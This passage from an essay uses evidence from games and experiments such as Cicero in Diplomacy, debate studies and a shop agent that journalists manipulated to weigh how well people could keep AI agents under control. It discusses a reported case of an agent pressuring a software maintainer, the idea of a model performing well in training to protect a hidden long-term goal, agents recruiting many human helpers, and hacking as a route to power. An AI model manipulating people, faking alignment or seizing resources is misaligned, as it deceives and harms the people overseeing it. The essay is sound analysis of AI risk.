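In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, and predict that control will mostly stay with people and organisations.

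This distinction explains much of what the games leave out. Diplomacy gives every player three or four supply centres, so a capable machine starts with as much power as anyone else. Outside a game, an agent has the money, accounts and permissions that somebody gives it or that it manages to take. Game results can't show how much it would get. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan makes the related point that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

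*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first and still become unlike those of earlier technologies. That seems logically right. A slow start gives people time to learn how to control AI, but they may not use that time well, and what they learn may not work on later systems.

### Does each part of the case hold up?

There is good evidence that people learn a machine's weaknesses when the weakness is gullibility. The journalists found ways to manipulate the shop agent within days, and the pupils in DoppelBot quickly learned to ask questions that a machine couldn't answer. But the coached debaters studied the model closely and gained little, because they couldn't type six times as fast. People may adapt well to a machine that makes mistakes but poorly to one that is simply faster.

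There is less evidence that people join forces against a machine. Groups of two to four people did not stop Cicero from winning most of its games, although they knew it was there. The rules also gave them reasons to fight each other. The journalists could share what they learned because none of them lost anything when a colleague got a free fish. Competing firms or governments are more like the Diplomacy players, since each may prefer to work with the machine if doing so helps against its rivals.

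Changing the rules looks like the most effective response. Slowing the models down erased their advantage over the debaters, and Anthropic improved its shop by requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times. In both cases, somebody already controlled the system and could impose the limit. A website could slow down every account that sends messages too quickly, but it would have much more trouble with an agent that spreads its messages over a thousand accounts, each typing at a human pace.

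#### AI on the human side

People would certainly use AI themselves, but the benefit depends on how much they add to it. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since programs improved greatly with AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. Cicero's advice helped Diplomacy players only slightly.

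If the human partner adds nothing, the conflict becomes one between AI systems, and the people on one side have to trust their helper. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised this problem in reply to *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. A system with a long-term goal of its own might perform well in training so that training doesn't change that goal. People might then mistake it for a helper with only short-term goals. The essay, by Barak and Edelman, had already argued that a long-term goal is unlikely to appear in every system unless it is connected with what the training rewards. None of the games in this field tests who is right.

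Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments that rely on the same few models may share the same weaknesses, so an opponent who finds one weakness could use it against all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that if both sides of a dispute need the best models, the companies that supply those models gain influence over both sides.

### The case that games understate the danger

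One reply to the reassuring argument is that the best tests with people, such as those of Cicero and the Werewolf agents, used old or small models, so current models might do better. But those tests don't show that newer models would win. People in Osaka did about as well against GPT-5.4 as against each other, while the models in the persuasion study, some of them equally new, beat every human group. Progress may be uneven across kinds of contest.

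Cicero won even after people had recognised it, so recognising a machine is not enough by itself to defeat it. But people can often block a machine they identify on a website, which a Diplomacy player can't do. Cicero's result is a better guide to conflicts in which the machine already controls something that people can't quickly take away.

Agents in games also face only a handful of opponents, while an agent in the real world could approach thousands of people. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal may not stop an agent that can ask many other people. If it asks 10,000 people for help and 1% agree, it gains 100 helpers. The agent in the shop had the opposite problem, because it faced many people and needed to resist all of them.

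Contacting many people also makes an agent easier to catch. If only one person in 1,000 reports it, 10,000 requests would produce about ten reports, and the chance of no reports would be less than 0.01%. So the danger depends on how many successes the agent needs and how quickly anyone acts on a report. An agent that needs one password could get it before anyone reads the first complaint, but one that needs 100 people to keep cooperating for months would probably fail.

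Finally, an agent in a real conflict doesn't have to win by talking. It might break into a computer system instead of persuading someone to open it. Cicero also seems to have won mainly through tactics, but its planner knew every rule of the game. Software is one of the few parts of the real world with similar conditions, because a program can often copy a system, attack the copy and start again after a failure. Barak and Edelman's point that nobody can reset the world is therefore weaker for hacking than for diplomacy. They think people with AI tools could also benefit from these conditions by proving mathematically that important software is free of certain flaws, leaving attackers less to find.
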